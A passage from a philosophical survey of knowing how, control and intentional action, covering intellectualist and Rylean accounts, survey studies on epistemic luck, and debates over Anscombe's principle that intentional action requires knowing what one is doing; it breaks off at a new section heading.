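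The other Ichiro is a skilled batter playing with friends when a new pitcher throws to him underarm, as in softball. He has never faced this delivery and has no view about whether his usual method of watching the pitcher and timing his swing will work. He tries it and hits the first pitch, through his reflexes and attention rather than luck. But he did not believe beforehand that his method was a way to hit this kind of pitch, so he did not know that it was. If know-how is propositional knowledge, he apparently hit the ball without knowing how. Carter and Shepherd conclude that anyone who wants to keep claim A should give up intellectualism.

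Pavese could reply that Ichiro might need only modest confidence in his method, since good batters fail most of the time. On her version of intellectualism, people who know how to do something need only know that some method is likely enough to succeed, and how likely is enough depends on the task. But Ichiro thinks that the new delivery may baffle him completely, and he has no record against such pitching. Even if he happens to have the right amount of confidence, it is doubtful that this amounts to knowledge.

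An intellectualist could say instead that this Ichiro knows how to hit a baseball in general, and that this is all claim A requires. That reply works for him but not for the batter who can hit only one kind of pitch. The two players are mirror images:

| What "knows how" means | Batter who hits one kind of pitch | Batter who tries his old method |
|---|---|---|
| General know-how | Lacks it | Has it |
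| Specific know-how, as propositional knowledge | Has it | Lacks it |
| Specific know-how, as an ability | Has it | Has it |

An intellectualist can therefore protect claim A from both cases only by switching between general and specific know-how. An anti-intellectualist can keep to specific ability throughout, but Carter and Shepherd think that a practical ability restricted to particular circumstances is most plausibly just control. If so, claim A is true but means only that intentional action requires control, which hardly anyone in this debate denies.

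### Surveys of ordinary judgements

Much of this argument relies on philosophers' verdicts about odd cases, and these verdicts might reflect their theories. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports five studies that presented such cases to about 1,100 people in the United States. Each participant read one story, in which an agent's belief was either ordinary or true only by luck. They then rated, from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree), whether the agent had the relevant propositional knowledge, knew how to perform the action, and performed it intentionally.

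In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague won a promotion. He believes that Ed won it and that a certain email address is Ed's. But Susan got the job and the address is hers, so his two mistakes lead him to email the right person. In another story, Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a lottery for one. In one version he picks a number and hopes it loses. In the other he knows that his boss has rigged the draw, and picks a number that will lose. Mary, a desert guide, leads her group towards what looks like water. In the lucky version it is a mirage, but a hidden pool happens to be in the same place. Silvia, a spy, has to send a radio signal at exactly 4pm. In the lucky version her clock stopped exactly 24 hours before she looked at it.

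The table gives the average ratings for know-how and intentional action, with the ordinary version of each story before the lucky one.

| Story | Participants | Knew how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, with two similar stories | 478 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Losing a lottery | 157 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Desert guide | 159 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
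| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

Luck clearly lowered ratings of intentional action in every study. It also lowered ratings of know-how in all but the original clock study, where the small difference could easily have been chance. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants in that study had taken the question to be about what Silvia usually knows how to do. When the researchers reworded it to specify that Tuesday and that device, a difference appeared, although it was still smaller than the one for intentional action. So the distinction between general and specific know-how seems to affect ordinary judgements as well as philosophers' arguments.

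Some of the stories change more than the agent's knowledge. Participants may have denied that Alvin emailed the winner intentionally because he thought he was writing to Ed instead. When he knows about the rigged lottery, he also gains control over whether he loses. The clock story is a cleaner test, because Silvia does what she means to do and only her belief about the time is lucky. Even so, the average rating for intentional action in the lucky version stayed above zero, so we can't say that participants ruled it out.

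In every study except the original clock one, Pavese and colleagues also estimated how much of luck's effect on judgements of intentional action ran through judgements of propositional knowledge and then of know-how. Their estimates range from about 20 to 44 percent. They take this as evidence that people rely partly on judgements about knowledge when deciding whether someone acted intentionally. But they varied only the stories, so they had to assume the order in which the judgements influence one another. A participant might equally have decided that Silvia did not act intentionally and marked down her know-how as a result.

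In data like these, a counterexample to claim A would be a participant who said that the action was intentional but denied that the agent knew how to do it. Averages don't show how many participants did this. In both versions of the lottery and desert stories, participants agreed somewhat more that the action was intentional than that the agent knew how to do it. Some of them may have rejected claim A in practice, or they may only have been more confident about whether the action was intentional than about whether the agent knew how to do it.

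The answers may also depend on who is asked. Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, argue that know-how can survive a kind of luck that destroys propositional knowledge. The usual example is a traveller who happens to see the one real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Carter and Shepherd report that in a 2019 survey they conducted with Pritchard, people who said they had training in epistemology were much more inclined than others to deny that someone in this position knows they are looking at a barn. Either training helps people see what others miss, or it teaches them to give the verdicts their teachers favour.

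Pavese and colleagues use their surveys mainly to check that their own verdicts are not products of their theory, and the surveys are well suited to this. The surveys can also show how people ordinarily think about intentional action, but a majority verdict on a few cases is not enough to establish a claim about every possible case. The stories vary what agents believe, but not how much they have practised or whether they could correct a mistake, so the surveys do not test the case of the paella cook, which may be the hardest for claim A.

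## Whether knowing how is a disposition to guide

Claim B has a strong form, that knowing how to do something is nothing more than a disposition to guide it, and a weaker form, that knowing how includes such a disposition. If the strong form is true, the novice who cooked a paella, ready to correct her mistakes, knew how to some degree while she was learning, and her success does not count against claim A.

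A thermostat is a problem for the strong form. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm. It corrects errors more reliably than most cooks do, but it doesn't know how to heat a room. A defender of claim B can answer that whoever set the dial, not the thermostat, is aiming at 20 degrees. The same answer works for Löwenstein's example in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*. His body has several mechanisms that correct shortcomings in his digestion, yet he doesn't know how to digest food. Even a doctor who understands these mechanisms doesn't use that understanding to digest her lunch.

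The answer does not work for Susie, who thinks she annoys Joe by smoking but actually annoys him by tapping on her cigarette packet. As Pavese and Beddor note in *Skills as Knowledge*, Susie monitors whether she is succeeding and would change tactics if Joe seemed indifferent. But she doesn't know how to annoy him. If he began to look bored, she might light another cigarette, tap the packet while doing so, and annoy him again without learning what annoys him.

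Know-how therefore requires more than an aim and a disposition to correct. Something must also connect the corrections to how the action actually works, and we can read the rival accounts of know-how as proposals about what makes that connection.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle held that a skilled person must apply standards as well as meet them. A child who has memorised the answers to multiplication problems gets them right but does not, in his view, know how to multiply. Löwenstein (2019), in *Concepts and Action*, develops this idea into a full account, on which know-how is a reliable ability to do something well, where the person's understanding of what it takes guides the performance. This understanding is a capacity to judge one's own and other people's performances as better or worse, and people guide what they do by acting on these judgements. The child who has memorised the answers lacks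 this capacity, since she could not find a mistake in someone else's long multiplication.

The judgements need not be conscious. Löwenstein's example of an automatic exercise of know-how is a passer-by who correctly reads an advertisement without wanting to. He also counts a routine as guided if the person has deliberately trained it to meet the standards. This makes his account less demanding than it sounds, but it stretches the word "guided" to cover behaviour that nobody is ready to adjust.

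Understanding what an activity takes sounds a lot like knowing facts about it. Ryle had an argument against reducing know-how to knowledge of facts, which Löwenstein reconstructs roughly as follows:

- Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing some fact about how to do it.
- To act intelligently, a person then has to apply that fact to the situation she is in.
- People apply facts well or badly, so applying this one takes know-how too.
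- Given the first step, this further know-how is knowledge of another fact, which she also has to apply, and so on.
- Nobody can perform an infinite series of acts in order to perform one, so the first step is false.

Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, rejects the third step. He thinks a situation simply triggers the relevant knowledge. Because this is automatic, it can happen well or poorly, but not intelligently or stupidly. Löwenstein replies that reading is often automatic too, and still exercises know-how. An intellectualist could instead treat the application of knowledge as a mere ability, like digestion. But much of what we admire in a skilled person is how she fits her knowledge to her circumstances, and on this view that would involve no intelligence.

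Kearl draws a more modest lesson from a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise asks Achilles about someone who knows that P, and that P implies Q, but doesn't see that Q. Achilles suggests that this person is missing the premise that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. The person accepts the premise and still doesn't see that Q, and no number of further premises will help. Kearl concludes that whatever connects people's reasons to what they infer or do can't be one more reason. He calls it ability-constituting knowledge, and holds that an agent who acts intentionally always manifests it.

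An intellectualist can accept this lesson by saying that knowing a fact in the relevant way includes being disposed to act on it. The regress therefore refutes only those forms of intellectualism on which a person could have the knowledge without being disposed to use it. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, makes a concession in the other direction. He thinks that people can exercise an ability directly, without first applying it, and that this stops the regress. But he also holds that people who know how to do something must know at least a few facts about what doing it well requires, because otherwise their disposition to correct themselves would operate without understanding, as digestion does. He accordingly argues that intellectualists and anti-intellectualists have each mistaken one ingredient of know-how for the whole.

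### Knowing a way to act

Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave the best-known intellectualist account in 2001. As Cath sets it out in *Know How and Skill*, a person S knows how to Φ if and only if there is some way w such that:

- S knows that w is a way for S to Φ, and
- in knowing this, S thinks of w under a practical mode of presentation.

The second condition is meant to handle cases like one in Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II*. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner believes it, and it is true, but she still doesn't know how to swim. According to Stanley and Williamson, she lacks a practical way of thinking about that way of swimming. Critics complained that they had left this notion mysterious.

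Pavese answers with a theory of what she calls practical senses. She finds examples in programming languages, where the meaning of an instruction can be a procedure built from operations the machine can already perform. For example, a machine that can only add can multiply 4 by 3 by adding three fours. Thinking of a task practically means breaking it down similarly into things one can already do. The beginner sees the stroke, but she can't break it down into kicks, pulls and breaths she can produce herself. If she could, she would thereby be able to swim.

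Pavese and Beddor use this idea in their account of skill, which they equate with know-how. On their account, a skilled person knows a means of doing the task, which is a series of actions that makes success likely enough. Both the means and the person's practical grasp of it must be reasonably good, which excludes a chef who can barely follow the worst risotto recipe on the internet. In a skilled action, the agent's intentions and knowledge of the means together guide what the agent does. Susie is not skilled at annoying Joe, because she doesn't know that tapping is a means of doing so.

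Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, mention a possible account of what it is for knowledge to guide action, from Peter Railton. He thinks that a norm guides people's conduct if, among other things, they tend to notice when they depart from it, feel uncomfortable, and try to return to it. That is very close to a guidance disposition. An intellectualist who adopted Railton's account would be accepting something like the weaker form of claim B, and would disagree with Ryle's followers mainly about what underlies the disposition.

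Cath goes further and replaces the practical mode of presentation with a practical way of believing. He adopts a theory on which believing something is having a suitable cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to say so and to skate warily. To believe practically that w is a way to juggle is to be disposed to succeed when one tries to juggle in that way, to adjust when something interferes, and to start each movement at the right time. Know-how is then knowledge of a fact, and guidance dispositions partly constitute that knowledge. Cath isn't sure that this view is true, because it depends on which theory of belief is right. But if the view is at least coherent, intellectualism is compatible with the weaker form of claim B.

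Cath also describes how recalling a fact helped him correct a performance. In backyard cricket, he sometimes tried to bowl a wrong-un, which spins the opposite way from a leg break, but bowled a leg break instead. He would then remind himself that the ball should come out more from the back of the hand, and his next attempt often worked.

Ellen Fridland doubts that knowledge of facts can account for control as fine as a skilled person's. Löwenstein presents her argument as a dilemma. If a tennis player's knowledge is general, such as that one should take the racket back early, it applies equally to every serve, so something else must adapt it to the height, spin and speed of each one. If she instead has a separate piece of knowledge for every kind of serve, something else must pick out the right piece from thousands that hardly differ. Fridland argues that the adapting or picking must itself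 be intelligent, and that the player's knowledge does not explain it.

Pavese suggests a reply based on Robert Stalnaker's remark that knowing something includes both having acquired information and being able to use it intelligently to guide action. Stanley and Williamson reply differently to a related objection from Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that experts respond too flexibly to be following rules. They hold that a skill is a disposition to form new knowledge as the situation changes. For example, a basketball player who fakes a move comes to know that this defender is likely to fall for a fake now, without consulting a general rule about when defenders do.

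Stanley and Williamson's reply deals well with the problem of picking, since the player has no store of facts to search. But it attributes the player's adjustments to a disposition, and Fridland can ask what makes that disposition intelligent. Some of those adjustments are also probably too small and quick for the player to know anything about them, in the ordinary sense of "know". Stalnaker's remark has a similar drawback, because the more fine control an intellectualist includes in knowing a fact, the less Ryle's followers have to disagree with.

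### The cyclist who explains it wrongly

Billy, the cyclist, begins a right turn by steering left but tells everyone he steers right. Kearl thinks Billy clearly has whatever knowledge it takes to turn intentionally, so this knowledge can be implicit and can even contradict what a person sincerely says. Kearl takes no side on whether this knowledge is propositional. An intellectualist can say that Billy knows the correct way to turn when he thinks of it practically, but believes something false when he puts it into words. Pavese suggests a similar answer for ball players, who shift their gaze ahead of a ball they are about to catch but believe they track it the whole time. She compares them to someone who thinks that a man he knows by name is honest and that the man in front of him is a spy, without realising they are the same man.

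Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, reach the opposite verdict on a case that looks similar. Irina, a figure skater, wants to do a salchow, a jump that starts from the back inside edge of one skate and lands on the back outside edge of the other. She wrongly believes that it starts from the front outside edge and lands on the front inside edge. But a neurological abnormality makes her perform a correct salchow whenever she tries to jump in her mistaken way, and she never notices. Bengson and Moffett say that she is reliably able to do the jump but doesn't know how to do it.

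Their argument relies on the principle that only one conception of how to do something can guide a person in any one attempt. If a mistaken conception guides Irina, she doesn't also have a correct one that guides her implicitly. But if Billy tries to turn in the way he describes, the same principle implies that he doesn't know how to turn a bicycle, which is hard to believe of a competent cyclist. Perhaps his explanation never guides his riding, and he gives it only when somebody asks.

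Claim B suggests another way to distinguish them, by what each would do if something went wrong. If Billy began to tip over, he would steer in whatever way restored his balance. If Irina felt herself taking off from the back inside edge, she would think it was a mistake and try to change it, so her corrections would be for the wrong jump. We could add that her abnormality turns each misguided correction into the right one. She would then be like Susie, succeeding and even recovering from failure in a way that has nothing to do with what she is trying to do. Billy's corrections are different because he learned them by riding and they respond to the balance he is trying to keep.

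### Three routes up a wall

Carter and Shepherd think that specific know-how, understood as an ability, is most plausibly just control. They also use Jim, the climber, to argue that control explains know-how. Jim believes that he can manage all three routes, but he knows how to climb only one. He lacks enough control on the other two because they include moves that he could rarely make.

An intellectualist can explain this too. Jim's beliefs about the two harder routes are false, and nobody can know a falsehood. His control makes one of his beliefs true, but that does not make the control itself knowledge, just as rain is not knowledge that it is raining. Cath considers the related worry that if know-how is knowledge of one's own ability, the ability must come first. He replies that the same dispositions can underlie both the ability and the practical belief, so neither comes first. Jim's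 case therefore gives some support to the view that know-how requires control, but does not show that know-how is nothing more than control.

Even the requirement is open to doubt, because Jim may lack grip strength rather than knowledge. Stanley and Williamson imagine two people who lift weights with the same technique. One can bench-press 100 pounds and the other 150, but they are equally skilled and differ only in strength. If a coach had taught Jim every move on the harder routes, and Jim could tell exactly where his grip would fail, it would be odd to say that he lacked knowledge.

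### A skater, a pianist and a light bulb

Bengson and Moffett claim that world-class figure skaters know how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air, although the two philosophers had not heard of anyone landing one at the time. They point out that "she knows how to do it but is unable to" sounds consistent when said of this jump but contradictory when said of adding. They also report that most English speakers in their surveys agreed that a ski instructor can know how to do stunts she is unable to do.

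The pianist who lost her arms is an easier case for ability accounts, because she keeps her general ability to play, whereas the skater has never been able to do the jump in any circumstances.

Cath's light bulb case tests whether knowing how to do something requires the belief about how to do it to be knowledge. Charlie looks up how to change a light bulb in a manual. A prankster wrote the manual and filled it with false instructions, but a printing error replaced the ones for light bulbs with correct ones. Charlie follows them and changes the bulb. Cath judged that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, although his belief about how to do it is true only by luck and so is not knowledge.

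The table shows whether each account implies that the person or device knows how. "In general" means that the pianist keeps her general know-how but has none that she could use in her present condition.

| What know-how is | Skater | Pianist | Light bulb | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to correct | Yes | In general | Yes | Yes |
| An ability | No | In general | Yes | Yes |
| A disposition to have the ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the disposition |
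| An ability that understanding guides | No | In general | Yes | No |
| Knowledge of a way to act | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A practical belief about a way to act | No | In general | Yes | No |
| Control | No | In general | Yes | No |
| Understanding of a way to act | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |

Kearl leaves open what ability-constituting knowledge consists in, so his account is compatible with several of these rows. The last row is Bengson and Moffett's view that people know how to do something if they know a way to do it, know that it is a way to do it, and have a correct and complete conception of that way. The thermostat is excluded from the control row only because the definitions of control that Carter and Shepherd discuss involve an agent's plans, intentions or attempts.

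The skater example counts against more accounts than any other example. It counts against Löwenstein, Cath, and Carter and Shepherd, who all connect know-how with being able to do the thing. It also counts against Pavese's practical senses, since the skater can't break the jump down into things she can already do. Stanley and Williamson used the ski instructor example themselves in 2001, but their formula requires the instructor to know a way for herself to do the stunts, and there may be no such way.

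Most of these philosophers can reply that people use "knows how" for two things. Löwenstein says that a sports teacher who can't do a trick may understand it fully, but that this understanding is only part of know-how in the full sense. Pavese distinguishes knowing how *one* could do something from knowing how one could do it *oneself*. Russian has different constructions for the two uses, so a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano in one sense but not in the other. Bengson and Moffett object that someone who merely knows how people do a jump may have confusions that would prevent a skater from even practising it. That is true, but a skater can clear up those confusions and still have more to master. The two-uses reply seems right, and only the second use matters for claims A and B, because they concern people who perform the action.

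Another view covers the skater and the pianist without distinguishing two uses. On this view, knowing how to Φ is a specific disposition to *have* the ability to Φ, not the ability itself. The pianist would have the ability if she had arms, and the skater would have it if she were strong enough. But the disposition must be one that extra strength would turn into an ability, not one that merely makes a person easy to teach. Pavese and Beddor describe Amanda, a bright pupil who daydreams through a lesson on quadratic equations. She would have caught on quickly if she had listened, but she isn't skilled at solving them. They use this case against Stanley and Williamson's view that skills are dispositions to have knowledge, and it raises the same problem for the view that knowing how is a disposition to have abilities.

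A bare disposition to correct accounts for the skater case surprisingly well. She might feel herself turning too slowly and pull her arms in, and she would be guiding the jump even though she was about to fall. This would be a good reason to prefer the strong form of claim B to an ability account if it weren't for the cases of Susie and the thermostat.

The light bulb case is a problem for any account on which know-how requires propositional knowledge that luck can destroy. Pavese and Beddor doubt that Charlie's belief is lucky in the relevant way. Usually, when a belief is true by luck, the person could easily have held it and been wrong. But without the printing error, Charlie would have read different instructions and formed a different belief. Pavese and Beddor also cite a survey in which ordinary people tended to say that he did know how one changes the bulb. Some lucky guesses would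 also pass their test for luck, such as a guess at the code of a lock that nobody has reset for years, but they can exclude those because the guesser has no good reason for the belief. Charlie has one, since people can usually trust a manual. This defence is reasonable, so the case is a weaker objection to intellectualism than Cath first thought.

Cath's own solution keeps the belief but allows it to be lucky. Carter and Shepherd see no problem, because for them Charlie clearly has control over changing the bulb, whatever he knows. But none of these replies considers what Charlie would do if the bulb stuck. He would presumably turn to the page on stuck bulbs, which the prankster wrote and no printing error has corrected. He knows how to change a bulb that gives him no trouble. Someone who has changed a few bulbs knows more, even if she could only recite the same instructions, and the difference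 lies largely in how she would adjust when something went wrong.

Claim B in its weaker form therefore fits activities such as changing bulbs, cycling and cooking, in which there is time to respond when something goes wrong. Darts is a harder case because a player can't correct a dart in flight. She can show a disposition to correct only in how she prepares and how she throws the next dart, as Ryle's soldier does when his later shots land closer to the target. A champion might, after an injury, forget each throw as soon as she has made it, yet hit the triple twenty as often as before. She could still lower her arm if her grip felt wrong, but she couldn't use a miss to adjust later throws. It seems wrong to say that she no longer knows how to hit the triple twenty. If she does know how, then for very short actions know-how can consist in control with hardly any disposition to correct.

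## Whether guidance requires knowing what one is doing

A driver who corrects a drifting car has to keep track of where it is going. Keeping track of what you are doing may seem to be the same as knowing what you are doing, and if it is, nobody can guide an action without knowing about it. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that intentional action requires this kind of knowledge. If you asked a man why he was sawing a plank and he replied that he didn't know he was sawing one, you would doubt that he was doing it intentionally.

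Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing practical knowledge. In *Acting as a Reason*, Russell contrasts it with the knowledge of someone who dials a friend's number by sitting on his phone. He learns from the ringing that he is calling somebody, but learning this does not make the call intentional. If he had decided to call, he would not have needed to find out. According to Russell, the central thoughts about practical knowledge are that nobody acts intentionally without it, that it does not come from observation or other evidence, and that the action happens because of it.

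Anscombe expressed the last of these by calling practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas. She imagined a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports, but as long as the workers obey him, he knows what they are building because he told them to build it. If a wall goes up in the wrong place, the mistake is in the building work, not in his idea of where the wall should be.

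It is hard to see how knowing something could make it happen. One answer is that an intention is a kind of belief. If intending to raise your arm is believing that you are raising it, the belief can cause your arm to go up and so make itself true. Russell objects that forming an intention would then be wishful thinking, since people usually decide to do something because they want to, before they have any evidence that they are doing it. Sarah Paul proposes instead that people infer what they are doing from what they know they intend. This is less mysterious, but it gives up the idea that the knowledge causes the action. Russell himself holds that practical knowledge is knowledge of how to perform an action, not knowledge about a particular performance. Anscombe's requirement would then come close to claim A, that intentional action requires know-how.

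Most philosophers take practical knowledge to be about the performance, and understand Anscombe's principle to be that a person does something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. The principle applies to an action under a particular description.

### The carbon copier

Davidson's carbon copier writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, intending to make ten legible copies. He has little confidence that he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom page. Davidson held that if the man is making ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally, even though he does not know he is making them. Piñeros Glasscock writes in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* that for many years philosophers of action agreed almost unanimously that such cases refute Anscombe's principle.

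Michael Thompson and Will Small replied that it depends on what the man can do if the bottom copy turns out illegible. Normally he would check the stack, remove the good copies and write again until he had ten. He is in the middle of making ten copies the whole time, and he can know this even if his first attempt falls short, just as someone can know she is driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn.

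Being able to try again makes him much more likely to succeed. Suppose he uses a fresh stack each time, and each stack has a 43 percent chance of giving ten legible copies. The chance that at least one of his first three stacks works is 1 − 0.57³, or about 81 percent, and with six stacks it is about 97 percent. He can be nearly certain that he will eventually succeed while doubting that the page he is writing now will work. So he can know what he is doing because he can guide the job, by checking the result and correcting it.

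Now suppose he has only one attempt. Thompson and Small accept that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he is making them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win, and Small to a slow, untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile.

Kirley thinks they have confused successes that surprise the agent with flukes. Suppose you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. Winning would hardly surprise you, because you will win five times in six, but it would still be a fluke. By contrast, a dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous at her recital that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but it will not be a fluke. Kirley's explanation is that flukes do not manifest know-how. The copier's success apparently does, since he writes as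 skilfully as he would if he wanted two copies or five, and he could probably do it again.

Kirley suspects that Thompson and Small assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that they know how. His counterexample is Michelle, who has not practised for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play the Moonlight Sonata. She sits down and plays it. She knew how all along, but she could not be sure of it until she had played. A deaf pianist in Michelle's position might be playing just as skilfully, but she would have to wait for a friend to listen to a recording to find out whether she still knew how. Her case counts against the reply that, at each moment, Michelle at least knows that she knows how to play the notes she has reached.

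This is convincing about know-how, but it does not settle the copier's case, because Davidson did not say how often the man's method works. He is like a good basketball player taking a shot if it works about half the time, but more like Small's runner if it hardly ever works. Piñeros Glasscock reports that in his online studies, people generally thought that agents in cases of this kind act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. He does not rely on these verdicts, since a well-supported theory can sometimes overrule intuitions about unusual cases. Instead, his argument against Anscombe's principle uses a general claim about knowledge.

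### Sisyphus and the dirty water

The argument adapts Timothy Williamson's argument about feeling cold. As a cold morning slowly warms up, a person reaches a moment when she only just feels cold. She can't distinguish this from how she will feel a moment later, when she will no longer feel cold. Even if her belief that she feels cold is true, it is too close to being false to count as knowledge.

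In Piñeros Glasscock's version, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier. By midnight it is much dirtier than the floors. Sisyphus is an expert at mopping and concentrates throughout. Piñeros Glasscock takes Anscombe's principle to mean that people who act intentionally know that they are acting intentionally, and he divides the day into milliseconds:

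- At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
- By Anscombe's principle, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them.
- Knowledge requires a margin for error. Sisyphus can't distinguish one millisecond from the next, so if he knows at one of them that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he must still be doing so at the next.
- So he is intentionally cleaning the floors one millisecond after noon. By Anscombe's principle he knows this too, and the reasoning starts again.
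- After about 43 million repetitions, he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.

But at midnight he is making the floors dirtier. Something in the argument has to go, and Piñeros Glasscock gives up Anscombe's principle.

A post on the Blog of the APA (2018) asks whether arguments of this kind work for practical knowledge. They seem to assume that finding out whether something is true has no effect on whether it is true. That is reasonable for feeling cold, but practical knowledge is meant to help bring about what the agent knows. Piñeros Glasscock answers a similar worry by returning to Anscombe's director. Suppose the electrician carries out the director's orders perfectly, while all the other workers ignore or bungle theirs. The director's beliefs about what the electrician is doing are true, but they are not knowledge, because he could easily have been giving orders to somebody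 else. This reply is strong because it grants the director his special source of knowledge and still shows that his orders can't make the workers obedient, just as Sisyphus's intention can't make the water clean.

The problem remains even if we claim only that people know what they are *trying* to do. Piñeros Glasscock imagines experimenters asking an exhausted patient to keep moving her finger for as long as she can. As she falls asleep, her effort fades into an idle wish. Near the end, she may still be trying to move her finger without knowing that she is.

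In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese accept the argument and weaken the principle so that someone acting intentionally must know that they are doing the thing, but need not know that they are doing it intentionally. Sisyphus therefore knows at noon that he is cleaning the floors. Given the margin for error, he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. But it does not follow that he is still cleaning them *intentionally*, so the principle can't be applied again and the argument stops.

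An example in Pavese (2022), *Practical Knowledge First*, independently supports the weaker principle. Mary, a basketball player, knows that a fan has put a device in her head. If she were about to miss, the device would take over her movements while making her feel still in control. She shoots, and the device never switches on. Mary takes the shot intentionally and knows that she is taking it, but for all she knows, the device is controlling her movements.

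Even with this repair, the argument can start again if some actions, such as greeting someone, are always intentional, as Anscombe thought. Diogenes greets dead souls as they arrive in the Underworld, one a minute from nine in the morning. His greetings become less and less hearty, until at midnight he lets the last soul pass without one. If every greeting is intentional, the weaker principle implies that whenever he greets a soul he knows he is greeting it, and so that he greets the next one too, including the last.

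Beddor and Pavese respond that no type of action is always intentional. Glen, a tourist, believes a taxi driver who tells him that people in this country greet each other by waving with the left hand. In fact they use the right, and waving with the left is an insult. When he meets someone, Glen mixes up his hands and waves with the right, and the other person waves back. Glen seems to have greeted him, but not intentionally, since he would have insulted him if he had carried out his plan.

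A more awkward consequence, as Beddor and Pavese say, is that there is a last moment at which Sisyphus cleans the floors intentionally. Just afterwards he is still cleaning them, but not intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. Yet he is mopping with the same aim and skill as before. It would be strange if this tiny change in the water made his action unintentional, unless losing the knowledge also meant losing control.

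### Control as a kind of knowledge

Beddor and Pavese think that guidance does require knowing what one is doing. On their theory, someone controls an action if and only if they know that they are doing it, and know this through exercising their knowledge of how to do it. Ryle's clumsy man may realise halfway down that he is tumbling, but not through knowing how to tumble, so he lacks control. Fred has to type a ten-digit code to stop a nuclear reactor from exploding. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, and they happen to be right, but he doesn't know how to type the right code or that he is typing it.

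Beddor and Pavese argue that guidance can't explain these cases without knowledge. Agents guide an action by adjusting it to keep it going to plan. This requires monitoring the action successfully, which on their view is naturally understood as knowing what one is doing. They argue that a well-founded true belief would not be enough. For example, Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché model, and her arrow goes through it and hits a real deer behind. She has a well-founded true belief that she is shooting a deer, but she neither knows this nor has control over it.

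Carter and Shepherd agree about this case but change the story. In their version, there are ten real deer, and invisible force fields protect all but one. Artemis happens to aim at the unprotected one and hits it. Many philosophers would say that she does not know she is shooting a deer, because she could so easily have picked another. But she controls the shot as well as any she has made. In the original story, she may have lacked a connection between her aim and the deer she hit, rather than knowledge.

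They also object that the theory is circular. It explains control partly in terms of exercising know-how, which presumably involves carrying out an intention. Excluding deviant cases like the climber's requires that the intention cause the movements in the right way, which most naturally means that the agent is in control.

Beddor and Pavese could follow Ernest Sosa, who says that a skilled success "manifests" the agent's competence and treats this relation as basic. Carter and Shepherd doubt that control would then have anything left to explain. The circularity does not refute the account, since every theory has to take something as basic. But if manifesting competence excludes lucky successes, the agent's knowledge of what she is doing is no longer needed to exclude them.

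### Skilled people who often fail

In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 percent of his official attempts, compared with a major-league average of about 26 percent. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that he got many of those hits intentionally, because years of practice gave him such fine control over his swing. But a batter who fails nearly two times in three does not usually know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. The paper also cites the golfer Justin Rose, who led the PGA Tour in putting from 10 to 15 feet, holing 43 percent. If Rose controls these putts without knowing that he is holing them, control does not require that knowledge.

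Shepherd and Carter conclude that knowledge requires more consistent success across similar circumstances than intentional action does. Kirley suggests a partial defence for Anscombe's followers. In many sports, the best thing to do depends on what an opponent is about to do, so a player has to rely partly on guesswork, and the success may not be fully intentional. The defence might apply to Pujols, who can't know in advance what the pitcher will throw, but it doesn't apply to Rose, because nobody is trying to stop his putt.

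A golfer also cannot control a putt once the ball is moving, so putting does not test guidance. Shepherd and Carter give a better example, in which Rick is shaving over a rough patch of skin and trying not to draw blood. This takes a deft touch, and he only sometimes succeeds. He can ease the pressure or change the angle of the razor as he shaves, so he is guiding the action. Yet when he succeeds, he may not know until he has finished that he was shaving without cutting himself. People can therefore guide an action towards an aim without knowing that they are achieving it.

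Defenders of the knowledge requirement can respond by weakening it. Pavese holds that an agent need only know that they are doing one thing in order to do another. The copier may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make them. Pujols likewise knows that he is swinging the bat in order to get a hit.

Carter and Shepherd reply that the means can be unreliable too. If Megan Rapinoe, a footballer, needs to put a certain spin on a free kick but manages it only 65 percent of the time, she does not know that she is putting that spin on the ball. Pavese can reply that Rapinoe still knows she is doing something simpler, such as kicking the ball. But in some cases, even the simplest things people do might go wrong too often for them to know they are doing them.

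That may be rare in practice, since people nearly always know something about the means they are taking. But this knowledge does not distinguish skill from luck. Al, who hit the bullseye after his second beer, knew that he was moving his arm in order to hit it. Pavese can exclude him because she also requires the agent's knowledge to come from know-how, but then the know-how, rather than the knowledge, distinguishes the professional from Al.

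Pavese adds a stronger condition for full control, which fits longer actions better. According to Pavese, a person in full control knows, or could know, what each part of the task is for as she comes to it. Someone who sits an exam unprepared may know she is answering questions in order to take it, but she does not control how it goes. The paella cook could meet Pavese's condition, since she knows how each of her steps serves the next.

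### The paralysed hand

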